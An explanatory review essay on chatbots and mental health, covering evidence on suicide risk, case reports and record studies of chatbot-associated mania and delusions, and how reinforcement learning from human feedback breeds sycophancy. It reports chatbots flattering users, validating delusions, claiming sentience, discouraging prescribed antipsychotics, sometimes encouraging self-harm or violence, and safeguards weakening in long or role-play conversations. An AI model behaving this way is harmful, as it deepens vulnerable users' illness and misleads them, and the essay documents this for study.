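Many young people find chatbots helpful. For *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026), McBain, Cantor and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. About 19.2% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, up from 13.1% a year earlier, and 91.7% of them said the advice had helped, according to AJMC's *AI Chatbot Use for Mental Health Advice Rises Sharply Among US Youth* (2026). AJMC adds that the high rating may partly reflect chatbots' tendency to affirm what users tell them. A teenager might therefore rate a chatbot as helpful even if it had agreed that nobody else could be trusted.

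Some users say that a chatbot kept them alive. Maples and colleagues, in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (2024), surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 30 of them said it had stopped them from attempting suicide. The researchers hadn't asked about this directly, so the students were less likely to be saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. But the study had no comparison group, and its sample was unlikely to include people whom Replika had driven away or made worse. The students also can't know what they would have done without Replika. Bereaved families who say that a chatbot caused a suicide can't know what would have happened without it either, so it would be inconsistent to accept one kind of testimony as proof and dismiss the other.

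Trials of therapy chatbots provide stronger evidence, but on symptoms such as depression rather than on suicide. A 2023 meta-analysis by Li and colleagues, cited by Nagata and colleagues, pooled 15 randomised trials and found that mental health chatbots reduced symptoms of depression and distress. Most of these chatbots were older and more tightly scripted than ChatGPT. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz and colleagues, 2025) tested a generative chatbot, Therabot, on 210 adults. After four weeks, symptoms of depression and anxiety had fallen more among those who used Therabot than among those on a waiting list.

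Depression is a major risk factor for suicide, so a treatment that relieves it might prevent some deaths. But clinicians helped to design Therabot, and staff checked its messages during the trial. Nagata and colleagues point out that therapy chatbots of this kind differ substantially from the products most people use. Comparing Therabot with a waiting list is also a weak test, since the people on the list get nothing. At the global suicide rate, a trial that followed 1,000 people for a year would have about a one in twelve chance of recording any suicides.

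Chatbots may well save some people and endanger others. The average effect on suicide risk could then be close to zero even if the families and the Replika users are both right.

### Which studies could settle it?

One practical option is a case-control study, which starts with the outcome and looks back. Researchers would take, say, 1,000 people treated in hospital after a suicide attempt and 1,000 similar people who had made no attempt, and compare how the two groups had used chatbots beforehand. If 30% of the first group had confided in a chatbot, against 20% of the second, the odds of having done so would be 1.7 times as high in the first group. Such a study is fairly quick and doesn't need millions of participants.

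Its weakness is that despair may itself lead people to confide in chatbots. Researchers would have to match the groups closely on earlier depression, previous attempts and trouble at home, and they might still miss something. They should also measure chatbot use from device records rather than memory, since people who have just survived an attempt, or relatives who have just read about a lawsuit, may remember it differently. Maheux and colleagues (2026) have shown that researchers can record young people's chatbot use passively instead of asking about it, and they call for studies that combine such records with measures of wellbeing.

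Researchers could also check whether people used a chatbot more in the week before an attempt than in earlier weeks. Because this compares each person with themselves, lasting differences between people, such as a difficult childhood, can't explain the result. But a sudden decline could still cause both the chatbot use and the attempt, and the rise in Adam Raine's messages is ambiguous for the same reason.

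Linking chatbot accounts to hospital and death records would show what happened to users after they closed the app. The numbers involved are very large. Suppose that researchers compare equal groups of users and non-users, and want an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual threshold of statistical significance. If chatbots doubled the suicide rate, they would need to follow about half a million people for a year. If chatbots raised it by a fifth, they would need nearly 10 million. Suicide attempts are easier to study, because WHO suggests that there may be more than 20 for every death among adults. With attempts as the outcome, half a million people might be enough to detect a rise of a fifth, provided that the records captured most of them. (Studies of medical records have so far looked mostly at harms such as delusions.)

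Even a large linked study would have to account for differences between users and non-users. Researchers could get around this by studying what happens when a company replaces a model, because the replies change for everyone at about the same time, whatever their state of mind. OpenAI says that its October 2025 update cut the share of unsatisfactory replies in conversations about suicide and self-harm by an estimated 65%. If the old replies were doing harm, suicide attempts among the affected users should have fallen after the update. A simple before-and-after comparison could mislead, since the season, the news and the mix of users change too. Researchers would also need to know how users were doing earlier, and the company's records may be limited. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, in Khaleej Times, reports that OpenAI was not yet searching chats for signs of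 self-harm or distress when disturbing conversations began to spread. This seems to conflict with the Raine complaint, according to which OpenAI's systems had been flagging Adam's messages. Perhaps the company had automatic flags that nobody was tallying.

The most convincing version would be a staggered release that gives the new model to a randomly chosen group of users first. Nobody would have to receive a chatbot that researchers believed to be harmful, because everyone else would keep their current model for a few more weeks. If the new model prevented suicide attempts, the people who got it early should make fewer of them in those weeks. Whether one model is safer than another is a narrower question than whether chatbots as a whole raise the risk of suicide, but it is the one a company can act on. OpenAI already decides when each user gets a new model. To learn what happened to those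 users, it would have to work with outside researchers who could access hospital and death records, with the users' consent or under strict privacy rules.

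## Can chatbot use cause or worsen delusions?

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality. People with psychosis may hear voices, talk in a way that nobody else can follow, or hold delusions. Stein-Erik Soelberg's belief that his mother was trying to poison him would be a persecutory delusion. People with a delusion of grandeur believe they have extraordinary powers or a historic mission, and people with a delusion of reference find messages meant for them in ordinary things, such as a news bulletin or a number plate. Psychosis can occur in schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and severe depression, and some drugs can bring it on.

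Mania is a period of abnormally high mood and energy, usually lasting a week or more. People in a manic episode hardly sleep, talk fast, jump from one idea to the next and take risks they would normally avoid. Some also develop delusions, typically grandiose ones, so a person can be manic and psychotic at once.

Many clinicians avoid the term "AI psychosis" because it seems to assume that AI is the cause. Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, prefers "AI-associated psychosis", according to UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* One of his patients takes a lot of showers during manic episodes. The showers are an early sign of the mania and don't cause it, and the same might be true of heavy chatbot use. *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 literature review, points out that even Sarma's term only describes two things that happen around the same time.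 The word "psychosis" may also be too broad, since many of the reported patients had delusions but no hallucinations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) instead uses "AI delusions", which names a symptom without implying a diagnosis.

### Two men with no psychiatric history

One of the clearest cases comes from Denmark. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Munkholm and Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties who began using ChatGPT intensely while writing his master's thesis. Neither he nor his family had a history of mental illness. He gradually turned from the thesis to deeply personal matters, at first asking for advice on self-development, and within eight weeks he was severely manic.

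His delusions were about the tariffs the United States imposed in April 2025. He believed that he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market, which would protect Europe from the tariffs. According to the report, ChatGPT consistently strengthened these beliefs. He wrote to several politicians about his ideas, and as his behaviour became more erratic, he agreed to enter a psychiatric ward. Doctors found no physical illness or drug use. They treated him against his will with benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, and the mania and delusions faded gradually after he went home. Seven months later, he had no symptoms and a full-time job.

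Munkholm and Østergaard conclude that the case supports the idea that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. Several common explanations were ruled out, including drugs, physical illness and a known family history. But this could still have been a first manic episode of bipolar disorder, which often comes in a person's twenties and without warning. Seven months of being well don't rule out that diagnosis, because people with bipolar disorder can stay well for long periods between episodes. Writing to a chatbot for hours about oneself might have helped to bring on the mania, or it might have been the first symptom. Østergaard has also been looking for such cases since 2023, when he suggested that chatbots might worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis.

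If chatbots contribute to mania, they may do so mainly in ways other than agreeing with false beliefs. In *Chatbots and delusions*, Østergaard proposes that a chatbot could boost an already elated mood, keep pace with racing thoughts, fuel a heightened sex drive, or keep people from sleeping. Sleep loss is the most plausible of these, because it is a well-known trigger of mania and chatbots are available all night.

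The second man, a patient in London in his thirties, also had no psychiatric history and no known family history. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) reports that he fell ill after taking large amounts of psilocybin, the active substance in magic mushrooms, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. Over the next six nights he slept about five hours in total. He believed that his brain had been rewired and perfected and that scientists should study it. He spent much of that time talking to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4o, and later gave his doctors a transcript.

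In the transcript, ChatGPT sensibly told him to get enough sleep, not to leave his job without a plan, and not to release an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts. But it mostly encouraged him. It wrote that he had "a billion-pound brain", and when he asked what mania was, it replied, "You're not broken. You're expanding". It also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic that doctors had prescribed in the emergency department. He declined the drug and said a chatbot's advice had influenced his decision.

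The doctors detained him under the Mental Health Act and wrote "no ChatGPT" into his care plan. Over two weeks on the ward, his sleep returned to normal and he became less grandiose. By then he was also taking olanzapine and no longer taking psychedelics, so his recovery can't show what difference the ban made. The patient called the episode a "drug, music, AI, spiritual psychosis". Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative.

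The evidence that ChatGPT affected his treatment is better, because the advice is in the transcript and he gave it as a reason at the time. But it was probably not his only reason, since he refused olanzapine again weeks later in a private clinic. The Danish patient's case is therefore stronger evidence that a chatbot can help to start an illness, and the London patient's that it can interfere with treatment.

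### What two health services found in their records

In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) used the records of Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee to find out how common such cases are. The centre gave mental health care to 215,712 patients between December 2022 and April 2026. The researchers searched the clinical notes for words related to AI, kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, and then read those patients' notes.

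This left 73 patients. In 28 cases, the notes described chatbot use that made the psychosis worse, and the researchers classified these as AI psychosis. Another 28 patients had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use. The remaining 17 had used AI for ordinary tasks such as finding recipes. The patients with AI psychosis were 0.013% of everyone treated, or about one in 7,700.

The researchers then sorted these 28 by the role the chatbot seemed to have played, using a scheme that the psychiatrist John Torous and two colleagues had proposed.

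| Role of the chatbot | Definition | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | Brings on new symptoms in someone previously healthy | 3 |
| Amplifier | Worsens existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas | 18 |
| Coauthor | Develops a harmful story together with the user over many exchanges | 0 |
| Object | Becomes what the delusion is about | 6 |
| None of these | | 1 |

Seventeen of the 28 patients (61%) were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with 29% of those who had delusions about AI without using a chatbot and 18% of those with unremarkable use. Most of the 17 must have had some symptoms before the chatbot made them worse, at least in the raters' judgement, because the researchers counted only three catalysts. The high share of first episodes therefore does not by itself show that chatbots are making healthy people ill. Of the 28 patients, 25 had a history of psychiatric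 medication and 16 had previously stayed in a psychiatric hospital.

Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, thinks that people in early psychosis are especially vulnerable because they are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). This is plausible, since someone who has had several episodes may already know what the strange feelings mean. But doctors may also ask more questions and look harder for a trigger when a patient first becomes psychotic. If so, they would record chatbot use more often in first episodes even if it did no more harm than in later ones.

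The count of 28 probably misses many cases, since clinicians don't routinely ask about chatbots and the search could find only notes containing its keywords. The search also left out anyone without a diagnosis of psychosis and anyone who went to another hospital. But the count relies on clinicians' impressions, so some of the 28 may not belong in it.

Bergson and colleagues write that their 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. "Converges" seems too strong, since OpenAI's figure is five times as high, covers one week instead of more than three years, and isn't limited to people whom a chatbot made worse.

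The researchers also note that 24 of the 28 cases date from after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for flattering its users. They add that their study can't show the model was the cause, because more than half of the study period came after that release, and both the number of chatbot users and doctors' awareness of the problem were growing.

Sidse Godske Olsen and colleagues had earlier done a similar study, with Østergaard as the senior researcher. They searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in the Central Denmark Region for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. Chatbot use seemed to have harmed 38 patients. The most common problem was delusions, in 11 patients, followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and eating disorders. Another 32 seemed to have used chatbots in ways that might help them, for instance to understand their symptoms or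 feel less lonely.

The Danish rate of about one patient in 1,400 covers all kinds of psychiatric harm. For delusions alone, the rate is about one in 4,900, fairly close to the Vanderbilt figure given how differently the two teams searched. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg." He also says that part of the rise in such notes probably reflects greater awareness among staff, and that the study doesn't establish a direct causal link.

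### Nineteen people's chat logs

Clinical notes rarely record what the chatbot wrote, so Moore and colleagues collected chat logs from people who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. They recruited participants through a survey open from September 2025 to January 2026, word of mouth, and the Human Line Project, a support group for people emotionally harmed by AI. Some participants had already told their stories to the press. The researchers excluded logs that they couldn't process or that showed no evidence of delusions, which left logs from 19 people, containing 391,562 messages. Most of the chats whose model they could identify were with GPT-4o.

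After reading samples of the logs, the team wrote 28 codes, each defining something a message might contain. One code covers messages in which the chatbot claims or implies it has feelings, another covers messages in which the user expresses suicidal thoughts, and several cover kinds of flattery. Because there were too many messages to label by hand, the researchers had Google's Gemini 3 Flash score each message from 0 to 10 on how well it fitted each code. They counted a score of 7 or more as a match for most codes, but required a 9 for the codes about self-harm and violence.

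They tested the model on 560 examples that human raters had also labelled. The usual measure of such agreement is kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much raters agree beyond chance, where 0 means no more than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If two raters agree on 90% of messages but would agree on 80% by chance, kappa is 0.5. The human raters reached 0.613 among themselves, and the model reached 0.566 against the human majority. This is respectable for such subjective judgements, but most of the model's errors were matches that the human majority did not find. In the half of the test that used randomly drawn messages, the model found 49 matches and the human majority found 25. Many of the published rates are therefore probably too high, some perhaps by a factor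 of two.

The model classified 15.5% of the users' messages as showing delusional thinking. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages and attributed grand significance to users or their ideas in 37.5%. The paper gives the share of chatbot messages with any form of sycophancy as more than 70% in one part and more than 80% in another. Two participants account for nearly half of all the messages, so any rate calculated across the whole collection depends heavily on them.

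The researchers checked every message the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, so these counts are more reliable. They confirmed 69 messages about suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. They also confirmed 82 messages about violence towards others. The paper is inconsistent about how often the chatbot encouraged violence, giving a third in some places and 17% in another. The lower figure may be a slip, because the chatbot discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases. One participant, who had come to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AIs, died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

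Individual chat logs show more clearly than the percentages how a delusion can grow. One user came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future after a chatbot explained some physics incorrectly. When they decided to notify space agencies, the chatbot flattered them. Another user, drawn into theories about AI sentience, showed a chatbot sceptical articles and their friends' objections, and it dismissed both. Both chatbots seem to fit the Vanderbilt table's description of a coauthor, although the Vanderbilt team found no coauthors. That is probably because a doctor's summary leaves out the back-and-forth that would reveal one, though such cases may instead be rare among hospital patients.

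All 19 participants believed that a chatbot had harmed them, and the study had no logs from people who stayed well. It therefore can't show whether the chatbots behaved differently with these participants than with other users. GPT-4o might have flattered thousands of equally heavy users just as much without any of them becoming deluded. The flattery could still have harmed these 19 if they were more vulnerable, but that can't be determined from the logs alone.

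The same problem affects the finding that conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. Romance may keep people talking, or people absorbed in a long conversation may be more likely to turn romantic.

A survey does include a comparison group, though it measures risk rather than illness. Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, questioned 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25 and used a standard screening questionnaire to identify those at elevated risk of psychosis. These people were no more likely than others to have tried generative AI. But among those who had, 22% of the elevated-risk group used it several times a day, against 10% of the rest. They were also more likely to regard it as a friend or therapist. Since the survey took place at a single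 moment, it can't show whether heavy use brings on odd experiences or the other way round. (The questionnaire put more than a quarter of the sample at elevated risk, and most of them will never have a psychotic episode.)

### New illness, worse illness or new content?

Clinicians and researchers explain these cases in three main ways. Chatbots might cause psychosis or mania in people who would otherwise have stayed well, worsen an illness already under way, or merely supply the content of the delusions.

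The Danish student is the strongest published evidence that chatbot use can cause new illness, and the three catalyst cases at Vanderbilt also support this. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a third kind of patient, a 26-year-old woman with no earlier psychosis or mania who came to believe she was communicating with a dead relative through ChatGPT. But she already had depression, anxiety and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and was taking prescribed antidepressants and stimulants, according to *Harrowing case report details a psychotic resurrection delusion* (Dolan, 2025). Stimulants can themselves cause psychosis in rare cases.

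Sarma, who helped to treat or write up that case, thinks a chatbot is unlikely to trigger psychosis or mania in someone with no underlying vulnerability, though he says nobody knows for sure. Vulnerability is hard to rule out because its first sign is often the first episode. Even a vulnerable person might have stayed well, or fallen ill years later, without the chatbot.

If chatbots caused a great deal of new illness, psychiatric services should be seeing more patients. Torous, who works at a hospital in Boston, expected a wave of them after reading the news reports, but it never came, according to Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026). But Sheffield and her colleagues began their study because they were seeing more patients with AI-related delusions, Psychiatric News reported. Both impressions could be right. Twenty-eight patients in more than three years is less than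 one a month, which staff at a busy clinic could easily overlook. More patients may also be having delusions about AI without any increase in the number who are psychotic.

There is more evidence that chatbots worsen an existing illness than that they cause one. Amplifiers outnumber catalysts by six to one in the Vanderbilt records, and the Danish patients were all receiving psychiatric care. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old in Canada who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. Doctors had already diagnosed psychosis and prescribed an antipsychotic when he began spending most evenings with a chatbot he called "Noah". It agreed with him that all chemicals are poisons and encouraged him to skip doses.

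His doctors switched him to monthly injections, so that he no longer had to decide about a pill every day, and worked with him to cut down his chatbot use. His delusions weakened over about three months. As in the London case, the patient got effective treatment and used the chatbot less at the same time, so the effects of the two can't be separated. But bad medication advice is a much simpler way for a chatbot to do harm than slowly reshaping someone's beliefs, and doctors can ask patients about it directly.

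The idea that chatbots supply only the content of delusions has historical precedents. In 1919 the psychoanalyst Viktor Tausk described patients with schizophrenia who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them, in some cases through invisible wires. Later patients believed they were receiving messages from radio and television. Carlbring and Andersson (2025) argue in *AI psychosis is not a new threat* that chatbots are the latest example of this pattern and that "AI psychosis" is probably a familiar illness in a modern form.

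The 28 Vanderbilt patients who had delusions about AI without documented chatbot use fit this account well. If people can have delusions about AI without using a chatbot, then the presence of ChatGPT in someone's delusion is weak evidence that ChatGPT contributed to it. The Danish student's delusion centred on American tariffs, but nobody suggests that the tariffs caused his mania. *Machine madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) reports another case involving drugs and similarly notes that delusions often reflect whatever preoccupies society at the time.

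Unlike a radio, a chatbot can answer its user, and Carlbring and Andersson accept that this interactivity may change the risk. A listener in 1950 might have believed that the newsreader was speaking to him, but the newsreader couldn't answer his questions or discuss his prescription. In the London transcript, ChatGPT answered the patient's questions about his state of mind and told him that he wasn't ill while doctors were trying to treat him. The comparison with radio probably holds for many people whose delusions merely feature AI, but not for someone like him.

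Sarma and his colleagues are asking psychiatric patients in San Francisco to share their chat logs, which the team will compare with what it knows about each patient's mental health. If the dates in both are accurate enough, the team could tell whether a patient's symptoms began before or after the heavy chatbot use.

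## Why do chatbots agree with users who are in danger?

When a manic patient in London asked ChatGPT what mania was, it replied that he was "expanding". The most likely explanation is that developers train chatbots partly on what people approve of, and people tend to approve of replies that agree with them. A chatbot trained this way will often agree with a user even when the user is ill or suicidal, unless something else in its training prevents it. That protection tends to weaken in long conversations.

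### How approval turns into agreement

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of text. To turn it into a chatbot, developers train it on examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes. The model writes replies to a prompt, a reward signal scores them, and the software adjusts the model to make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely.

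A computer can check the answer to a sum, but not whether someone should stop speaking to their sister. For questions like that, developers show people two replies and ask which is better. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and then scores new replies in their place. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this method, whose full name is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In its usual form, the reward model gives replies A and B the scores *r*(A) and *r*(B) that best fit the raters' choices:

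probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

The scores therefore reflect what raters like, which is often but not always what is true or good for the user.

Training can turn a mild preference into a strong habit. Suppose that raters choose a reply that agrees with a user's false belief over one that corrects it 60% of the time. The two scores then differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. In the idealised case that Shapira and colleagues analyse, training multiplies the odds of an agreeing reply by e^(0.41β), where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. If the model agreed 20% of the time beforehand, it would agree 27% of the time at β = 1 and 65% of the time at β = 5. (This assumes that all agreeing replies get one score and all corrections another.)

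Their tests on real reward models had more mixed results. The team took quiz questions, added a mistaken suggestion from the user, and generated 64 replies to each that agreed with the suggestion and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When the researchers then had a model write many replies and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the rest. Training on approval can therefore make a chatbot either more or less truthful. But raters can look up the answers to quiz questions, and they presumably find it harder to spot a bad reply about a stranger's marriage or visions.

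Raters may prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect that this bias is strongest when people rate replies to their own prompts. They didn't test this, but ChatGPT's thumbs-up button collects ratings this way, so a user with a delusion can rate the chatbot's response to it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest documented case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI began releasing on Thursday 24 April 2025. OpenAI later acknowledged that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

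The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. For example, a user may give a thumbs-up when the chatbot praises their plan to quit their job, then regret the plan a month later, after the rating has already gone into the training.

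Before the release, a few expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. But none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. The test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, so the company released it. The user trial had the same weakness as the new reward signal, since both depended on whether people liked the replies. OpenAI later called the decision "the wrong call" and promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over such problems.

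This is a company's early assessment of its own mistake, and outsiders can't check it. Because the company released the changes together, the assessment also can't show how much the thumbs-up data contributed. The update was live for less than a week, so it doesn't explain crises that developed over months, such as Adam Raine's. Sycophancy also appears throughout the chat logs that Moore and colleagues collected, so it wasn't limited to that week.

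### What long conversations add

A chatbot writes each reply by continuing the text of the conversation, including its own earlier replies. If it has already agreed that a restaurant receipt contains hidden symbols, that agreement is part of the text it continues, so its next reply may be more likely to be consistent with the agreement than to retract it.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tried to measure this effect in the chat logs of 19 people, apparently the same group that Moore's team had studied. A language model labelled whether each message endorsed a delusion. The researchers then assumed that each delusional message makes later ones more likely and that this effect gradually fades, and they estimated four such influences.

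| Influence of delusional messages | Initial strength | Turns until half has faded | Average build-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Strength and build-up are measured in log-odds, so an increase of 1 multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 2.7. A user's delusional message strongly affects the chatbot's next reply, but the effect fades quickly. The chatbot's own earlier messages have the largest lasting influence, on average roughly tripling the odds that its next message endorses a delusion. If this is right, removing flattery would solve only part of the problem, because a chatbot could still stick to a delusional story already in the conversation.

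The order of the messages doesn't prove cause, since a user might have been getting worse for other reasons. The statistical model also uses only the labels, so if a user kept returning to the same subject without openly stating a delusion, the chatbot would seem to be influencing itself.

A theme can persist even when the user starts a new chat, because ChatGPT can carry over details from earlier ones. This is convenient for someone with a nut allergy who wants recipes, but it may also let a delusion continue from one conversation to the next. OpenAI says memory has made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a general effect.

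Role-play also weakens the usual limits, because a chatbot writing fiction is supposed to write things that aren't true. If a user asks for a story about an AI that has become conscious, the chatbot will write the AI's lines. Mehta and colleagues report that some conversations seemed to begin as role-play or fiction and slowly turned into sincere belief. Adam Raine also got answers by saying that he was writing a story.

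Safeguards also become less reliable as a conversation grows. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) describes a 40-turn test by OpenAI on suicide and self-harm. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer acceptable replies as the number of earlier messages rose, while the October version was more consistent, so developers can reduce the decline. One likely reason for the decline is that developers have mostly tested safety in short exchanges. According to Morrin and colleagues, even newer multi-turn tests tend to stop at five turns, whereas a harmful conversation can run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks.

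Newer models can still flatter users while disagreeing with them. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, an audit by Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), one research assistant noted that GPT-4o grew more sycophantic as a chat went on. Another found that GPT-5 consistently challenged a user's false claims but often began with a short line that seemed to validate them. These notes describe individual chats, so they don't show how often either behavior occurs.

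### How a rational user can be misled

It is tempting to think that only a gullible or confused person would be taken in. But someone can reason correctly and still end up with a false belief if they are wrong about where their evidence comes from. Bayes' rule, the standard account of how to revise a belief, makes this easy to see:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the belief is true ÷ probability if it is false)

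Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that her colleagues are secretly monitoring her, which is odds of 1:9. She describes her suspicions to a chatbot that she assumes is neutral, and she treats each supportive reply as twice as likely if the suspicion is true as if it is false. Each supportive reply therefore doubles her odds, and after four they are 16:9, or 64%.

Her arithmetic is correct, but if the chatbot would have supported her whatever the truth was, its replies are not evidence, and her confidence should still be 10%.

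If she knows about the bias, she can allow for it. Suppose she knows that the chatbot agrees automatically half the time. The other half of the time it is neutral, and has an 80% chance of supporting her if she is right and a 40% chance if she is wrong. The overall chance of a supportive reply is then 90% if she is right and 70% if she is wrong, a ratio of about 1.29 instead of 2. Four supportive replies raise her confidence that she is right to only 23%.

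Real users don't know how biased their chatbot is and have to work it out as they go. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. Their imaginary user starts out giving each of two answers to a question a 50% chance of being right, then states an opinion in each of 100 rounds. The chatbot has two pieces of weak evidence. When it is neutral, it reports one of them at random. When it is sycophantic, it reports whatever best supports the opinion the user just stated, even if it must invent something. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations for each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer.

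This almost never happened with a neutral chatbot. It was significantly more common when even a tenth of replies were sycophantic, and it happened in half of the conversations when all replies were. The user's first opinions happened to lean one way, the chatbot supported them without aiming to persuade, and the user then stated the same opinion more often.

The researchers tried two remedies, and both helped only partly. A chatbot restricted to true statements could still mislead users by selecting which truths to report. Users warned that the chatbot might be sycophantic noticed when it flattered them most of the time and stopped trusting it, but moderate flattery was harder to detect and still produced more false certainty than a neutral chatbot did. Combining the remedies did not remove the risk, because a one-sided selection of facts is harder to recognise than a series of false statements.

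In this model, though, the danger must be small for users who know about the bias. By Bayes' rule, a user who starts out 50% sure of a falsehood and understands how the chatbot works will become 99% sure of it in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over all the levels of bias the user thought possible. Chandra and colleagues accept that the increase in risk can be slight, but they quote Sam Altman's remark that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people.

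The simulation shows that even a rational person can be misled, but not that any actual patient fell ill this way. The simulated users never lose sleep and have no one else to ask, whereas the woman in the example could talk to a colleague. Real users may also do worse than these ideal ones. Chandra and colleagues mention two men, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but kept believing what the chatbots said.

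In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) report an experiment that supports part of the theory. They asked 557 people to guess the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "goes up by two". Each participant made three guesses and got another example from a chatbot between guesses.

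When GPT-5.1 had no special instructions about which examples to choose, 5.9% of participants found the rule, and the group's confidence rose by 5.4 points out of 100. Among participants who got random sets of even numbers, 29.5% found it, and confidence fell by 56.8 points. When the chatbot was instructed to praise people's thinking, 11.8% found the rule, which was no worse than with the ordinary chatbot. The harm therefore seems to have come more from examples that fitted people's guesses than from compliments. However, this was a five-minute puzzle with nothing at stake, and people may hold on to a belief about their family for different reasons.

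### Advice about a quarrel

Flattery may also affect people who are well, for instance when they ask for advice about a quarrel. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the writers of all these posts to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time.

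The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in a quarrel from the forum and read a reply that either backed them or told them they were wrong. In the third, they talked to a chatbot for eight turns about a real quarrel from their own lives. According to an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, this chatbot was GPT-4o, instructed to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. Participants rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or make amends, both on a seven-point scale. The table gives the difference in ratings between the sycophantic and critical versions.

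| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the quarrel. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support. Yet people rated the sycophantic replies as better and were 13% more likely to say they would use that chatbot again. Many didn't seem to notice the flattery, perhaps because it came in neutral, almost academic language. In one example from Stanford University (2026), a user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, and the model wrote that his actions, "while unconventional",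 seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

These were randomised trials, so the replies very probably caused the differences. But there was no neutral group, so some of the effect may come from the critical chatbot making people feel guilty. The researchers found that people often read neutral replies as support. In the live chats, nobody had established who was in the wrong, so some participants may have had no reason to apologise. The study also measured what people intended to do straight afterwards, which may differ from what they later did.

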